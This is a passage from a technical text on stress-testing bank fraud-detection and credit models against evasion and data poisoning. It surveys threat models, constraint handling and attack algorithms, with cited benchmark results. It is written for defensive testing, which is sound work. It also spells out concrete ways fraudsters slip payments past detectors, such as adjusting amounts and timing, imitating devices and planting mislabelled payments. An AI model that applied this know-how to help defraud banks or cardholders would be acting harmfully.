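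A fraudster might be able to plant a trigger without touching the database, by making real payments between accounts they control. Nobody would dispute these payments, and the bank would correctly label them as legitimate. But Kühlem et al. and Tajalli et al. put poisoned records directly into the training data, so their results don't show whether this would work.

Kühlem and colleagues suggest that attackers can corrupt a model more easily through periodic retraining and uncontrolled outside data than by tampering with a well-protected training set. The evasion-to-poisoning loop can affect any retraining, including a routine refresh. Purchased or merged data mainly increase the risk of false labels and backdoors, because more people outside the bank can add or change records before the bank receives them.

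A bank can also inherit the loop through a merger, when it retrains on the other bank's data. Any frauds the other bank never found are labelled as legitimate in that data, even if the buyer is careful with its own labels. Harmless differences in how the two banks define fraud can have a similar effect, so a suspicious pattern in the merged data isn't proof of an attack.

### Checks before training

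Paladini and colleagues tested one check, which compares new records with a trusted sample. The other checks described here are based on how the attacks work, and their performance has not been measured on fraud data.

For each dataset, the bank can record who collected it, over what period, who assigned the labels and by what rules, and who has changed it since. It can also compute a digital fingerprint of each file on delivery and compare it with the fingerprint of the file used in training. If the two differ, someone changed the file in between. This check can't detect problems that were already in the data when the supplier delivered them.

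Labels need the same attention. A supplier that labels every undisputed payment as legitimate after a week will pass on more mislabelled frauds than one that waits three months. When two banks' data is merged, staff can check whether both banks labelled similar cases the same way.

The bank can delay confirming labels, keeping undisputed payments out of the training data until customers have had time to report fraud. In the simulation by Paladini and colleagues, a 60-day wait would have kept all the missed frauds out until the two-month attack was almost over. By then, many real victims would have complained and the bank could have corrected the labels.

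Waiting doesn't protect the customer's features, because a missed fraud changes the account's averages immediately. The bank could leave unconfirmed payments out of the averages as well, but it would then be slow to recognise legitimate changes in spending.

The bank also has to wait equally long before adding frauds and legitimate payments to the training data. If it adds confirmed frauds immediately but waits three months to add legitimate payments, the newest part of the data will contain only fraud. The model may then learn that anything recent, such as a newly released phone, is suspicious. Giving unconfirmed payments a low weight avoids this problem but lets some poisoned records into the training data.

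One way to detect poisoned records is to compare new data with a trusted sample, which staff build by verifying a set of records, for example by asking customers whether they made the payments. A common method then measures how far each new record is from the trusted ones and removes the most distant. This can catch crude poisoning, but it fails when the poisoned records imitate the victim's normal spending.

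Suppose a customer's transfers average €1,800 with a standard deviation of €900, and the filter removes anything above €4,500, which is three standard deviations above the average. A fraudster who has studied the account sends €2,000, and the filter keeps the transfer because it is well within the normal range. The filter also removes a legitimate payment, the customer's €6,000 deposit on a car.

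Removing records whose labels disagree strongly with the model's prediction doesn't help either. The fraud got through because the model gave it a low score, and the bank then labelled it as legitimate, so the score and the label agree.

Paladini and colleagues tried two outlier detectors against their attack. One compared each record with a random sample of others, and the other was a neural network trained to reproduce normal records. Neither helped consistently. When the attacker had no knowledge, the change in average theft ranged from a 19% decrease to a 46% increase, depending on the detector and the bank's model. The researchers attribute this variation to the choice of victims. Their own countermeasure, training on imitation frauds, reduced the average theft for all six systems.

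Checking records at random isn't enough to find such an attack either. If 100 of 476,000 transfers are missed frauds, a random sample of 5,000 will contain about one. Investigators have a better chance if they concentrate on transfers to new recipients, or on accounts where amounts have risen steadily, although many of those will be legitimate.

### Checks after training

A team can look for corrupted data by training the model with and without each source. Suppose the new dataset combines the bank's own records with data from a merged bank and a device-data supplier. The team trains one model on everything, one without the merged bank's records and one without the supplier's data, then tests all three on the same verified payments. Suppose the full model catches 80% of all fraudulent payments but only 45% of those sent to newly opened accounts. If the model trained without the merged bank's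 records catches 78% of the fraudulent payments to new accounts, the team should examine those records more closely.

Some differences will appear by chance whenever the training sample changes. The team can estimate this variation by retraining several times, each time leaving out a different random group of records the same size as the source. Only a clearly larger difference suggests that the source itself is responsible.

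Test payments without the trigger won't reveal a backdoor. The team can instead score the suspect source's records with the model trained without them. Payments labelled legitimate that get a very high fraud score may be part of a backdoor or simply mislabelled. This check can miss clean-label poisoning because the poisoned records fit their labels.

To isolate missed frauds in the bank's own history, the team can leave out particular months or groups of recipient accounts. Leaving out whole sources can't isolate these frauds, because every model version trained on that history learns from them.

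**Searching for newly passed groups.** The team scores the same payments with the old and new models, collects those that only the old model would have stopped, and looks for features they share. If there are 400 such payments and 60 of them go to three recently opened accounts, investigators should contact the customers before the bank releases the model.

The search should cover the training records as well as recent payments. A fraudster may not use a backdoor until after the model's release, so the trigger might not appear in any recent payment, but the poisoned training records must contain it. A fraudster who spreads the missed frauds over many recipients and ordinary amounts leaves no obvious group, so the bank depends on customers to report the fraud. Each confirmed report gives investigators a recipient account or device they can trace through the rest of the training data.

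## What can a fraudster change, and when does a test attack count as a success?

Before attacking a retrained model, testers define what their simulated fraudster can do in a threat model. It lists the features the fraudster can change (the mutable features), the rules a valid record must obey (the domain constraints), the cost of each change and the gain from a successful fraud. In one experiment on loan data, attacks with the same perturbation budget produced either about four valid changes of decision or nearly 3,000, depending on how the testers applied the domain constraints.

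### Writing the threat model

For the headphones purchase, a threat model could look like this (the €40 is an invented price):

| Field | Can the fraudster change it? | Rule for a valid record | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Yes, by choosing another product | Positive and within the card's limit | Lower resale value |
| Time | Yes, by waiting | Not in the future | The cardholder may cancel the card |
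| Device | Yes, with software that imitates the cardholder's phone | Exactly one device type | €40 |
| Past payments | No | None needed | None |
| Ratio to weekly average | Only through the amount and time | Must match the payments behind it | Cost of changing those fields |
| Supplier's device-risk score | Only through the device | Within the supplier's scale | Unknown |

The list of features a fraudster can change can be short. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) used IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 600,000 online payments. They let the attacker change only the card type, email domain and device type, because they could describe how a fraudster would change each one and estimate the cost. By contrast, with data on home-loan applicants, they let the attacker change 28 of 33 features.

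A fraudster can't change a cardholder's past payments, but one who opened the account can build its history with real payments. Frankart, Simonetto and Cordy (2026) studied a similar situation on the Ethereum blockchain in *The Feature-Space Illusion*. Attackers there can't edit a detector's features directly, so they have to shift them by making real transactions. Against one of the seven types of neural network tested, 78.4% of attacks succeeded with two or three transactions, which cost very little compared with the proceeds of the fraud. A bank that treats all account history as unchangeable would miss this kind of attack on accounts that fraudsters open themselves.

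Domain constraints can apply to one feature or to several. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from phishing-website detection. A yes/no feature can't have the value 0.5, and if 100% of a page's links are empty, 20% of them can't lead to other sites. The first rule follows from the feature's definition, but the second may not be written down anywhere.

Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore use software that looks for such rules in the data. Each rule takes the form of a denial constraint, a set of conditions that no pair of records may meet together:

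For all records x and x′: not (condition 1 and condition 2 and …)

In payment data, one rule might be that payments with the same card number must have the same card network. The software accepts a rule even if a few records break it, since real data contain errors. A rule may still be a coincidence. If a bank has operated in only one country, the software could produce a rule that every payment is in euros, and the test would then reject valid attacks in other currencies.

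Constraints matter because a bank's systems may reject an impossible record before the model scores it. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) evaluated more than 200 neural networks on five datasets, including loan applications. Among models trained without attacks, how well a model resisted attacks that ignored the constraints was unrelated to how well it resisted attacks that obeyed them. So a bank that tested only with attacks that ignored the constraints could choose the wrong model.

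### Carrying a change through to the computed features

When the fraudster cuts the price of the headphones from €180 to €122, the features computed from it also change. Its ratio to the weekly average falls from 7.2 to 4.9, and the week's total, including the new payment, falls from €330 to €272. If the tester lowers the amount but leaves the ratio at 7.2, the model receives a record that no real payment could produce. It will probably still stop the payment, so the tester will miss an attack that works.

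Changing the time of a payment has less obvious effects. Suppose the fraudster waits until morning, and two of the cardholder's €15 payments drop out of the seven-day window. The remaining four total €120, so the average rises from €25 to €30, and the limit, which is five times the average, rises from €125 to €150. The fraudster can then spend more without changing the cardholder's history.

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, developed a way to handle these effects at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. They worked with about 34 million online card payments and a model with about 250 computed features. Their method alters the raw fields and then updates the computed features in four steps:

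1. Change categories and simple numbers, such as the location. Fields that depend on each other change together.
2. Shift the time of the payment and update the features that count or add up payments over a period.
3. Change the amount and update the same features again.
4. If the fraudster switches to another card, reset the features that describe the card's history.

Some updates can be calculated exactly. In an example from Melo and colleagues, a card's payments in the past hour total 1,200, including the current payment of 100. If the attacker cuts that payment to 50, the total becomes 1,200 − 100 + 50 = 1,150. Any ratio that uses the total must then be updated too.

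Recomputing every feature after changing a payment's time would be slow, because the software would have to redo which payments fall within each period. Melo and colleagues estimated some values instead. For a large shop's monthly number of payments, they looked up the average for the new hour, since moving one payment hardly affects it. For a single card with few payments, they trained a separate model to predict how the features would change. They removed from the fraud-detection model the features they couldn't estimate well, which barely affected its performance. A bank that kept such features in its production model would need to compute them exactly or accept a less reliable test.

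Working backwards from a computed feature to the payments behind it is harder. If an attack algorithm raises the number of payments in the past 24 hours from 5 to 12, the tester has to find seven more payments that could fall within that period, and moving them would change other features. Starting from the raw fields avoids this problem because every altered record then corresponds to something a fraudster could do.

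After a major retraining, the threat model needs another full review, even if fraudsters' abilities haven't changed. A new data supplier may add a score that nobody has yet tried to manipulate. A new product may have a higher payment limit, and a merged bank may allow card types that the old rules would reject. If the retrained model uses a 30-day average instead of a seven-day one, the same €122 payment produces a different ratio. The tester can start from the existing list of raw changes, but has to check each change against the new features and rewrite the calculations that connect them.

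### One attack under four sets of rules

*FraudBench* is a set of tests for fraud and credit-risk models that measures how much the treatment of constraints affects the results. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, applied it to four public datasets. In the main comparison, they attacked a small neural network with full knowledge of the model, using an algorithm that altered each record in ten steps. The rules differed between four versions of the test:

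- **Unconstrained attack (A).** The algorithm changes any feature within the perturbation budget, even if the result is impossible.
- **Filtering afterwards (B).** The tester takes the records from the unconstrained attack and discards those that break a rule.
- **Repair during the attack (C1).** After each step, the software corrects certain features so that they obey the rules, and the attack continues from the corrected record.
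- **Repair with a mask (C2).** The software also prevents the attack from directly changing any feature that the attacker couldn't control.

One step of the last version works like this:

next record = repair(limit(current record + m · proposed change))

The mask m is 1 for a mutable feature and 0 for an immutable one, so multiplying by m cancels any change to an immutable feature. The function "limit" keeps the record within the perturbation budget, and "repair" then makes the corrections. The unmasked version sets m to 1 for every feature.

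For the Lending Club dataset, which contains consumer loans, the main repair concerns the monthly instalment. With a loan amount L, a monthly interest rate r and a term of n months, it must equal:

instalment = L · r(1 + r)^n / ((1 + r)^n − 1)

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of $332.14. Suppose the attack lowers the loan to $9,000 and sets the instalment to $340. The repair changes the instalment to $298.93, the only value consistent with the new loan. This is a simple case of the propagation that Melo and colleagues use for payments.

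The repair for IEEE-CIS fixes categories that an attack has made invalid. Models often store a category in one-hot form, with a separate column for each possible value. If the columns stand for Visa, Mastercard and American Express, a Visa card is (1, 0, 0). An attack might turn this into (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. The repair sets the largest value to 1 and the others to 0, which gives a Mastercard, (0, 1, 0).

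The table shows how many records obeyed all the rules and got a different prediction. Each figure is the average of three runs with different random seeds, which control the experiment's random choices. Sparkov is a dataset of simulated card payments.

| Version of the test | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained attack (A) | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Filtering afterwards (B) | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
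| Repair during the attack (C1) | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repair with a mask (C2) | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

On the Lending Club dataset, filtering out invalid records made the model look almost impossible to attack, because the attack algorithm was not constrained to produce valid records and almost never did. With that constraint added, the algorithm found hundreds of times as many successful changes within the same budget.

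Filtering also distorts the PR-AUC. On IEEE-CIS, the unconstrained attack reduced it from 0.433 to 0.075, but filtering returned it to 0.433. Zeng and colleagues warn that the filtered figure measures how many attacks the filter removes, since the invalid records no longer count. A bank that looked only at this figure might think the model had resisted the attack.

The fourth dataset, of anonymised card payments, has no known constraints of this kind. As expected, filtering made no difference there.

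#### Why the mask worked in opposite directions

As expected, attacking the model on IEEE-CIS was harder when a mask limited which features the attacker could change. PR-AUC under the masked attack was 0.412, close to its original value. Zeng and colleagues explain that the model relied heavily on features outside the attacker's control.

On Lending Club, the mask didn't protect the model because borrowers could change features that the model relied on, such as the loan amount. This doesn't explain why the number of valid changes rose, but the share of changed predictions that came from valid records may. Without the mask, about 2,830 predictions changed, and 73.2% of them (2,071) came from valid records. With the mask, 2,832 changed, all from valid records.

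The mask therefore barely affected how often the attack changed a prediction. It mainly stopped the attack from producing invalid records. One Lending Club rule, for example, is that a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. The instalment repair doesn't correct violations of that rule, but an attack that changes neither number can't cause one.

On IEEE-CIS, the mask removed most of the attack's effect. The same calculation gives about 198 changed predictions without the mask (93.7 of them valid) and 4.3 with it.

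A mask can also make a model look safer than it is. The fraudster can't directly edit the ratio of the headphones' price to the weekly average, so a tester might mark it as immutable. The ratio would then stay at 7.2 while the price fell to €122, and the attack would fail. The test should block direct changes to a computed feature but recalculate it when the raw fields behind it change, as *FraudBench* does with the loan instalment.

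### Which changed predictions help a fraudster?

Zeng and colleagues' published algorithm counts an attack as a success whenever it changes the model's prediction. This includes honest payments that the model now stops as well as fraudulent payments that it now passes, but a fraudster who wants to steal money gains only from the fraudulent payments.

The difference could be large because about 96.5% of IEEE-CIS payments are legitimate. If 90 of the roughly 94 valid changes were honest payments that the model newly stopped, only four would help a fraudster. Zeng and colleagues don't report how many changes went in each direction, so their counts are upper limits on successful evasions. The 2,832.3 for Lending Club can't be read as the number of bad loans approved.

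Their PR-AUC under attack has a similar problem, because part of the fall may come from raising the scores of borrowers who repaid, which a dishonest borrower has no reason to do. About 20% of the Lending Club loans ended in default, so a random ranking would have a PR-AUC of about 0.20. The lowest possible value, with every default ranked below every repaid loan, is about 0.11. The unconstrained attack and both repaired versions brought the model to 0.105, so they almost completely reversed its ranking.

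Other researchers define success more narrowly. Melo and colleagues attack only frauds, and Kireev and colleagues count only cases that the model classified correctly before the attack. For the Lending Club data, Simonetto and colleagues specify that the attacker wants to reverse a rejection. A test of fraud evasion can combine these conditions with the threat model:

success = 1 if the record is fraudulent, the model stopped the original and passes the altered version, the altered version obeys all the rules, and the attack is worth its cost; otherwise 0

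A test attack succeeds if a fraudulent payment that the model originally stopped gets through at the bank's real threshold after the tester changes it. The tester divides the number of successes by the number of frauds that the model originally stopped. If the bank sends suspicious payments to reviewers, the tester must also decide whether moving a payment from "block" to "review" counts as a partial success.

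The altered record should also still represent fraud. Buying cheaper headphones with a stolen card is still fraud, but loans are less clear. A borrower who would default on $20,000 might repay $8,000, so a model that approves the smaller loan may be making the right decision. Tan and colleagues require the true label to stay the same. Kireev and colleagues don't, because they consider any feasible change that achieves the attacker's goal within budget a threat. Their approach suits attackers with a clear goal, such as getting money from a stolen card, better than it suits ordinary borrowers.

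The *FraudBench* results have other limits. Zeng and colleagues used a random 10% of each dataset and split it at random into training and test records. The test therefore doesn't show how a model performs on later payments, or how retraining on new payments changes it. Three runs is also a small number when fraud is rare. For the anonymised card payments, each test set would contain only about ten frauds, and the PR-AUC before any attack varied widely, with a mean of 0.683 and a standard deviation of 0.189.

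### Small changes and affordable changes

Researchers who attack image models usually keep each change too small for a person to notice. *FraudBench* sets a similar limit. Each feature can move by at most 0.1 on the model's scale, which for a numeric feature is a tenth of its standard deviation. If payments have a standard deviation of €200, the fraudster can change the amount by only €20. Any fraudster could cut the headphones' price by €58, but that change would exceed the limit.

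Changes to categories are even more restricted. The attack can move a Visa card, encoded as (1, 0, 0), only as far as (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). Visa still has the largest value, so the repair turns the record back into a Visa card. Unless the software rescales these columns, the repaired attack can never change a category. Kireev and colleagues also used IEEE-CIS, but they let their attacker change only categories. The two experiments therefore test different kinds of attack, and a model could do well in one and badly in the other.

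Kireev and colleagues give the attacker a budget in money and add up the cost of each changed feature. They argue that similarity to the original is the wrong standard for this kind of data. Replacing an Android phone with an iPhone, for example, has a price, but there is no way to say whether it is a small change. The cost can also depend on the direction of the change, since making an account look older may be expensive while making it look newer is easy.

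A fixed budget still treats every fraud as equally valuable. Kireev and colleagues also model an attacker who considers the profit:

profit = gain from the fraud − cost of the changes

The attacker goes ahead only if the profit reaches a chosen minimum. In the main experiments, the gain stays the same whatever the attacker changes, which doesn't fit a fraudster who chooses a cheaper product. Attacks tested without this assumption showed no significant difference.

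Suppose a fraudster can resell goods for half their price and wants at least €10 in profit. The table compares the €122 headphones with a €2,000 laptop bought with a €40 imitation of the cardholder's phone.

| Limit on the attack | Cheaper headphones | Laptop with imitated phone |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature may change by 0.1 | Excluded | Excluded |
| One raw field may change | Allowed | Allowed |
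| Changes may cost up to €30 | Allowed | Excluded |
| Profit must be at least €10 | Allowed, profit €61 | Allowed, profit €960 |

The €30 budget excludes the more profitable attack. Limiting the number of changed fields allows both attacks, but would also allow a fraudster to spend €500 on one change to steal €100. Ben-Tov and colleagues limit both the number of features changed and the size of each change. This requires no price list, but it doesn't show whether an attack would be profitable.

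Tan and colleagues provide some evidence that fraudsters respond to cost. According to statistics from the payment firm they worked with, more than 60% of fraudsters stopped buying new accounts for their attacks when the accounts became more expensive. Tan and colleagues don't give the size of the price increase or explain how the firm identified the fraudsters who stopped, so we can't tell from this figure how many fraudsters a given increase would deter.

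The attacks that doubled that firm's loss rate in January 2023 show why a test that allows only small changes may be too narrow. Tan and colleagues argue that such fraudsters can change amounts and account ages as much as they can afford to. The doubled loss rate doesn't prove that each change was large, and part of the increase may reflect more attempts. But a test limited to small changes would exclude much of what those fraudsters could try.

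Cost estimates depend on judgement. At Feedzai, Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts and used their answers to assign points to each change:

| Change | Cost in points |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the internet address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time | Up to 18 |
| Amount | Up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

The attacker could shift a payment by up to a week and change its amount to between 2% and 500% of the original. Melo and colleagues describe the values as illustrative, but the order of the costs affects the test. A budget of 30 points rules out changing cards, and a budget of 65 allows it. They found changing cards very effective for evading the model, so a tester who overestimates its cost could exclude one of the most important attacks.

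At the payment firm, security experts sorted 302 features into three groups by how costly they were to falsify. Each expert then estimated the cost for one typical feature per group, assuming that a successful fraud brought in $100. The averages were $42.25, $72.25 and $81. If these costs are additive, a fraudster could profitably falsify any single feature or two from the cheapest group, but no other combination. By contrast, *FraudBench* lets the attacker change every mutable feature at once, but only slightly.

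Kireev and colleagues point out that a bank can use a low estimate of an attacker's costs if it doesn't know the exact figures. If the model withstands every attack within the budget at the estimated costs, attackers with the same budget and higher costs will also fail. The estimate has to stay low enough as prices change. For example, a test with a $40 budget would exclude buying a six-month-old account at the $42 that Tan and colleagues reported, but a $2 price cut would put it within reach.

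## Which attacks are run against the retrained model?

Once the threat model is written, an attack algorithm searches for a permitted change that gets a fraudulent record past the retrained model. Testers run the search on the organisation's own copy of the model, away from live payments, where they can score a record as often as they like.

The algorithms differ mainly in what they need from the model:

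| Attack family | What it needs | How it searches | Models it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (CAPGD) | The slope of the model's output | Follows the slope in small steps | Neural networks, logistic regression |
| Evolutionary (MOEVA) | Fraud scores | Mixes and selects altered records | Any, including trees |
| Score-based (Square Attack, ZOO) | Fraud scores | Tries changes and compares the scores | Any, if the changes are large enough |
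| Decision-based (HopSkipJump) | Only "pass" or "stop" | Moves along the decision boundary | Any |
| Transfer | A surrogate model | Attacks the surrogate and reuses the results | Any |
| Reinforcement learning (FRAUD-RLA) | Only "pass" or "stop", over many attempts | Learns which values tend to pass | Any |
| Exact verification | The full structure of the trees | Rules out every possible alteration | Tree models |

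### Following the slope and evolving records

A neural network's score changes smoothly, so software can calculate how a tiny change in each feature would affect it. Together these slopes form the gradient. Constrained Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent (CAPGD) uses the gradient to alter a record step by step. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, give its update rule, which in simplified notation is:

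next x = repair(limit(x + η · sign(∇L*(x))))

L*(x) = L(x) − Σᵢ penalty(x, ωᵢ)

The loss L measures how wrong the model's prediction is. Raising the loss on a fraud lowers its fraud score. ∇L* is the gradient of the adjusted loss, and "sign" keeps only its direction for each feature. The step size η changes with the attack's progress. As in *FraudBench*, "limit" keeps the record within the perturbation budget and "repair" corrects rule violations.

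The penalty is zero when the record obeys the rule ωᵢ and grows with the size of the violation. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) turns the rule a ≤ b into the penalty max(0, a − b), and a = b into |a − b|. A loan applicant with 14 open accounts but only 12 accounts in total gets a penalty of 2. A step that brings the two numbers closer lowers the penalty and so raises L*.

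Suppose the gradient is −0.8 for a payment's amount and +0.1 for its hour, and η is 0.05. On the model's scale, the amount falls from 1.20 to 1.15 and the hour rises from 0.40 to 0.45. Although the amount affects the loss eight times as strongly, both move by 0.05 because "sign" discards the size of the gradient.

The CAPGD attack relies on a model's gradient, and boosted trees give it almost no gradient to follow. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat their CAPGD results for XGBoost, a common program for building boosted trees, as results without an attack. A tester who missed this would wrongly report that the model resisted the attack perfectly.

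MOEVA is an evolutionary search that doesn't need a gradient. It starts with a group of altered copies of one fraud, then repeatedly combines them, adds random changes and selects the best for the next round. The selection is based on each copy's fraud score, its distance from the original and its total penalty for broken rules.

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs the fast gradient attack first and then the slower evolutionary search. For tree models, it relies entirely on the evolutionary search.

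Djilani and colleagues attacked models trained on Lending Club loan data, using ten steps of CAPGD and 100 rounds of MOEVA. The table shows each model's recall, which here is the share it rejected of the applications it should have rejected.

| Model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9% | Not applicable | 10.3% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | Not applicable | 27.5% |
| TabTransformer | 70.2% | 36.9% | 5.6% |
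| STG | 66.0% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| TabPFN, version 2 | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% |

TabTransformer and STG are neural networks designed for tabular data. TabPFN and TabICL are foundation models trained in advance on artificial tables, and they classify a new record using labelled examples supplied with it.

TabTransformer had the highest recall without an attack. A tester who ran only CAPGD would have measured its recall under attack at 36.9%, but adding the evolutionary search reduced that to 5.6%. The gap was wider for TabICL on a dataset of phishing websites, where recall was 82.9% under CAPGD and 20.2% under CAA.

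The results don't support a general ranking of tree models. The random forest withstood CAA better than XGBoost on the loan and phishing data. On the hospital data, XGBoost's recall fell from 80.4% to 35.7%, while the random forest's started much lower and fell from 49.3% to 11.0%. None of the three datasets contains card fraud.

A longer search can also change the result. Increasing MOEVA from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved both foundation models' recall under attack on the phishing data, but made no meaningful difference on the loan data.

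In a 2024 benchmark, Simonetto and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of resistance to attack. Five neural networks had accuracies between 66.4% and 69.5% on the loan data, but between 0% and 53.6% under CAA. Djilani and colleagues reused models from that benchmark, so the two studies aren't independent evidence.

### Attacking a tree model through its answers

Black-box attacks don't need a slope, so they are useful even to testers who have the whole model. A score-based attack changes a record and uses the resulting difference in fraud score to choose its next change. ZOO, for example, estimates a slope by changing one feature at a time. On a tree model, the change has to be large enough to cross a split, or the score stays the same.

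Square Attack makes random changes to blocks of features and keeps those that help the attack. It was developed for images, where a block is a square of neighbouring pixels, but neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated.

A decision-based attack uses only the model's decision. HopSkipJump starts from an altered record that passes and moves it as close as possible to the original fraud. The headphones example shows how this works on a tree model. The €180 purchase is over the bank's limit, which is €125 now and €150 if the fraudster waits eight hours. The tester can change the amount and the time:

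1. **Choose a starting point.** An immediate €30 purchase passes.
2. **Search between it and the original.** The midpoint, €105, passes. The next midpoint, €142.50, doesn't, but €123.75 does. After seven tries the tester has a purchase of €124.92 that passes.
3. **Try small variations.** The tester varies the amount by a few euros and the time by up to an hour. The cheaper purchases pass and the dearer ones don't, whatever the time.
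4. **Take a step and search again.** The algorithm moves towards cheaper purchases, then searches back towards the original. It ends up at about €125 again.

The search has missed the better attack because changing the time by one hour doesn't show what happens after eight hours. The algorithm finds it from a second starting point, a €140 purchase nine hours later, which passes. Searching between that purchase and the original leads to one of about €144 after eight hours. Slightly later purchases pass there and slightly earlier ones don't, so the algorithm moves an hour later and searches back towards the original again, reaching about €148. Another round reaches the €150 limit.

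A tree model can have many such separate regions in which payments pass, so testers should start a decision-based attack from several points.

In 2021, Cartella and colleagues ran ZOO, HopSkipJump and an earlier decision-based method, Boundary Attack, against an XGBoost model. They used 82 risky loan applications from a German credit dataset, all of which the model had caught. Switching from the software's default threshold to the model's own threshold of 0.192 raised the success rate of all three attacks from 0% to 100%.

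After corrections for impossible values and fields that applicants can't edit, the ZOO attack altered 153 fields that a human reviewer would probably check, or about two per application, while HopSkipJump altered 418, or about five. In one case ZOO changed only the status of the applicant's current account, which lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. Cartella and colleagues didn't set a fixed limit on the changes, so the 100% success rate means that every application had some version that passed, but that version may have needed many changes.

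### Surrogates and transfer

Testers who have the retrained model may still want to know what an outsider could achieve without it. They can alter fraud cases to evade a surrogate model and score them with the retrained one. The old model is a natural surrogate because fraudsters have had time to discover its weaknesses.

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tried this approach against models trained on a bank's transfers from 2014 and 2015, with artificial frauds added. The bank flagged the 1% of transfers with the highest fraud scores. The attacker knew nothing about the models but had the same bank's transfers from 2012 and 2013 and a month of each victim's payments. The attacker trained a random forest on the older transfers as a surrogate, chose the amount and time of each fraudulent transfer, and submitted only those that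 the surrogate passed. Paladini and colleagues later used a similar surrogate in their poisoning simulation.

In one scenario, the attacker tried to steal €16 million from 160 victims, with ten transfers of €10,000 from each victim. The shares of money stolen in the table are calculated from the amounts Carminati and colleagues report.

| Bank's model | Ordinary recall | Submitted frauds that passed, no knowledge | Planned money stolen, no knowledge | Planned money stolen, full knowledge |
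|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 60% | 17% | 31% |
| XGBoost | 94% | 84% | 32% | 57% |
| Neural network | 87% | 89% | 40% | 68% |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 99% | 49% | 99% |

When the attacker had full knowledge, every fraud it submitted got past all four models. This was bound to happen, because the attacker's surrogate was a copy of the bank's model and screened out any fraud that would have failed. The amount of money stolen is more informative, since it also reflects the frauds the attacker had to give up. The passing rate is averaged over victims, so a victim with one submitted fraud counts as much as a victim with ten.

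The random forest resisted the attacks best, but the four models rank in the same order on ordinary recall, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from resistance to manipulation and how much from better fraud detection in general. Knowing the bank's features didn't help the attacker much. In this scenario, it even slightly lowered the passing rate against the random forest, XGBoost and the neural network.

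Carminati and colleagues also tried gradient attacks, assuming an insider who could edit the computed features directly. Two of the three methods fooled the model they targeted at least 98% of the time, but only 16.1% of their altered records also fooled another model. For the third method, the share was 9.3%.

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, report a far higher transfer rate. They used a public dataset of anonymised European card payments from 2013 and attacked a logistic regression with the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

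altered x = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

With ε set to 2.2, the model's recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56. A random forest also missed 34 of the 36 frauds that got through, a transfer rate of 94%.

The size of the changes may explain the high rate. The attack moved all 30 features by 2.2, whatever their scale. In one example, the payment fell from €19.73 to €17.53 and took place 2.2 seconds later, both small changes. The other 28 features are mathematical mixtures of hidden original fields, so a fraudster can't set them one by one. Fok and colleagues didn't test whether random changes of the same size would have fooled the random forest.

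Djilani and colleagues found that the surrogate most similar to the target model isn't always the best one. On the loan data, a direct CAA attack lowered XGBoost's recall to 10.3%. Attacks prepared on VIME, a neural network, lowered it to 10.2%, while attacks prepared on a random forest, which is tree-based like XGBoost, lowered it only to 42.1%. A possible reason is that gradient attacks change a record as much as the perturbation limit allows, while the evolutionary search used on tree models also minimizes the change. The resulting records may barely pass the surrogate, which makes them more likely to be caught by another model.

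Transfer attacks worked less well on the phishing data. The best surrogate lowered XGBoost's recall to 46.6%, while the direct attack lowered it to 16.3%. Testers who want to simulate an outsider should therefore try several types of surrogate, and shouldn't use transfer as a substitute for attacking the model directly.

### Learning which payments pass

The attacks so far start from a particular fraud and change it. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) argue in *FRAUD-RLA* that a card fraudster can choose many of a transaction's values freely and has no original transaction to preserve. The fraudster also doesn't know the card's payment history, which affects the fraud score.

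FRAUD-RLA uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. It divides the features into those the attacker controls, those the attacker knows but can't change, and those the attacker can't see. Each attempt has four steps:

1. A small neural network receives the known features, such as the card type.
2. It produces a probability distribution over the controlled features, including how they vary together, and the software draws values from it.
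3. The fraud-detection model evaluates the complete payment, including the hidden features. The reward is 1 if the payment passes and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The software adjusts the network so that values like those that passed become more likely.

Lunghi and colleagues compared FRAUD-RLA with simpler attacks that draw values at random, either evenly across a range or from a distribution fitted to genuine payments. The table gives FRAUD-RLA's average success rate over the first 300 and 4,000 attempts, next to that of the best of these simpler attacks.

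| Data and model | Attacker's control | First 300 | First 4,000 | Best sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated payments, neural network | History hidden | 80% | 97% | 33% |
| Simulated payments, random forest | History hidden | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated payments, random forest | All features | 15% | 75% | 86% |
| Real card payments, neural network | A quarter of features | 88% | 96% | 26% |
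| Real card payments, random forest | A quarter of features | 46% | 64% | 34% |

On the simulated payments, the random forest caught 82% of ordinary frauds and the neural network caught 81%. With the history hidden, FRAUD-RLA got past the neural network nearly every time but did hardly better than chance against the random forest.

Testers can easily make 4,000 attempts on their own copy of the model, but a real fraudster can lose a card with each failed attempt, so the results for the first 300 attempts are closer to a practical threat. Lunghi and colleagues also made detection unusually simple by balancing the data so that frauds were as common as legitimate payments. Because the real card data are anonymised, they picked at random which features the attacker controlled.

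### Proving that no attack exists

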